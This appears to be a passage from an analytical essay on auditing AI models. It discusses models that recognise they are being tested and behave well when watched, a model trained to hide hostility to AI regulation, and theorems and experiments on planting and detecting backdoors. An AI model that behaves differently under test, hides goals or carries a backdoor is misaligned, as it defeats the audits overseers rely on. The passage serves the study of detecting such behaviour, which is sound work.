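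The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When asked about the motive behind some coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said they were tests, but when asked where the tasks came from, it usually did. The scores also depended on which model had written the records of real use. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

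Models sometimes say unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam said it was being tested at similar rates in safety evaluations and in real use, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

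The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens every borrowed method that infers its ordinary behaviour from its answers to test prompts, including paired prompts. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both answers in a pair will look fine and the auditor will find no difference between them. Inputs chosen for their statistical properties may be especially easy to recognise. A cryptanalyst can send a cipher thousands of meaningless blocks, but an auditor who sends a chatbot the letter "x" every hour may stand out, because few customers do this. Recognition matters less if the auditor only wants to know whether a service has changed its model, because the answers can reveal a change even if the model recognises the test.

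### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries. Their most general argument is that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but can't rule out others with queries alone.

Access to the model's internals would give auditors other kinds of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Conversations can only provide examples for and against. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers. Internal access would also let auditors test a model separately from the filters around it, and retrain it to look for abilities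 it normally doesn't show.

Auditors can also search for harmful prompts more efficiently if they can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They concede that these calculations are harder to use on text and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

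They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Cryptanalysts already have something similar, because under Kerckhoffs's assumption they know everything about a cipher except the key. A model's weights are much harder to interpret than a cipher's design, so even full access would not put an auditor in the same position. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for deeper access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, emphasising that a model can behave very differently depending on how a company deploys it and that queries can't cover every possibility.

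AI companies have objected to giving outsiders this much access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Another objection is that auditors might leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work at its offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell would also prefer on-site audits, but consider them infeasible for now.

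AuditBench provides the strongest evidence for black-box methods, since its three best tools need no access to a model's internals. On one version of a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, investigators with chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that identifies concepts in the model's activations raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. Across the models with the stronger training against confession, tools that used the internals reduced the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

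Sheshadri and colleagues' results are good evidence that current tools for reading a model's internals add little to well-designed prompting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the investigators couldn't retrain the models or search their training data, and even the best black-box tools hardly helped with the most difficult models. The researchers also note that their main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

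### A game between an attacker and a defender

A theorem can show what is possible for any auditor, including one with better tools than today's. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
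3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender must judge one particular input, as a monitoring system might while a model is in use. The defender can inspect the whole function and collect its answers to other random inputs.

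The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could disguise the removal of a backdoor as the insertion of one. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose f to answer 1 on the trigger and f* to answer 1 on a different, random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on a random input, and an unrelated input on which it answers 0.

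Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Detection is therefore nearly certain if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is around 1/d or larger, the defender may do no better than guessing. An attacker can use d inputs whose answers are all independent and change just one, and nothing about the other answers will make the changed one look odd.

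To win, the defender predicts what a normal function would output for the suspicious input. The defender makes each prediction from a fresh sample of inputs and their outputs, and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the function's actual output. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker altered. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs are small enough, and the defender wins more than 99.8 per cent of the time. If ε is one in 1,000, the samples can contain only about 200 inputs, which is too few for reliable predictions.

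Although random prompts are less likely to trigger a rarer backdoor, it is easier to detect in this game because the defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, and a backdoor that alters fewer inputs interferes less with the samples.

A defender with limited computing time can still win if the class is easy to learn from examples. Some classes allow even quicker methods. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the given input led to an unusually long series. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can reliably win for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes nearly anything a practical program could compute.

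An auditor has a harder task than this defender, because nobody supplies the suspicious input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant behaviours that no efficient black-box test can find. More access gives auditors more ways to find a fault, but the paper also proves that, for some training methods, even full access to the model and its training data is not enough.

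### Worst cases and ordinary training

These impossibility results show that undetectable behaviours can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Srivastava, whose bounds on black-box evaluation also concern worst-case models, says that typical models may not behave this way. It would be surprising if models concealed behaviours cryptographically by accident, for the same reason that Carlini and colleagues didn't expect networks to resist weight extraction by accident.

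Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise reason. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by adding examples to the training data, labelled according to whether they contain the trigger. If this works, the training process can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn to recognise the trigger too, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

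Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of sixteen numbers. In one experiment, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 lists with the trigger, the models recognised it in new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. In another, the trigger depended on all sixteen numbers through a secret formula, and both sides' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of guessing. For three published kinds of backdoor, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words, the two sides' average accuracies differed by no more than two percentage points.

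This is reassuring about cryptographic concealment but helps a black-box auditor little, because the auditor has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger's rule from such examples, which is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, an existing search method that uses the model's weights produced examples good enough for reconstruction when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but it usually failed with ten.

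A trigger that is easy to learn from examples can still be too rare to find with random prompts. This obstacle doesn't depend on cryptography, so it applies to ordinary models as much as to worst-case ones.

Christiano and colleagues are also cautious about applying their game to ordinary training. They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. Such behaviour arises from the model's structure and training data, so no attacker has to make it work for a random trigger. They doubt that training would produce the cryptographic construction in their proof, but think it could make a model hard to interpret in a looser sense. They also worry about defences that rely on learning what a normal function would do, since a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour.

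The impossibility results matter more if an auditor suspects that someone with control over the model has tampered with it. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor requires the attacker to do more than label training examples. Records of how the developer built and trained the model might therefore help an auditor more than further queries. Even in the case that Christiano and colleagues prove is hard, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.
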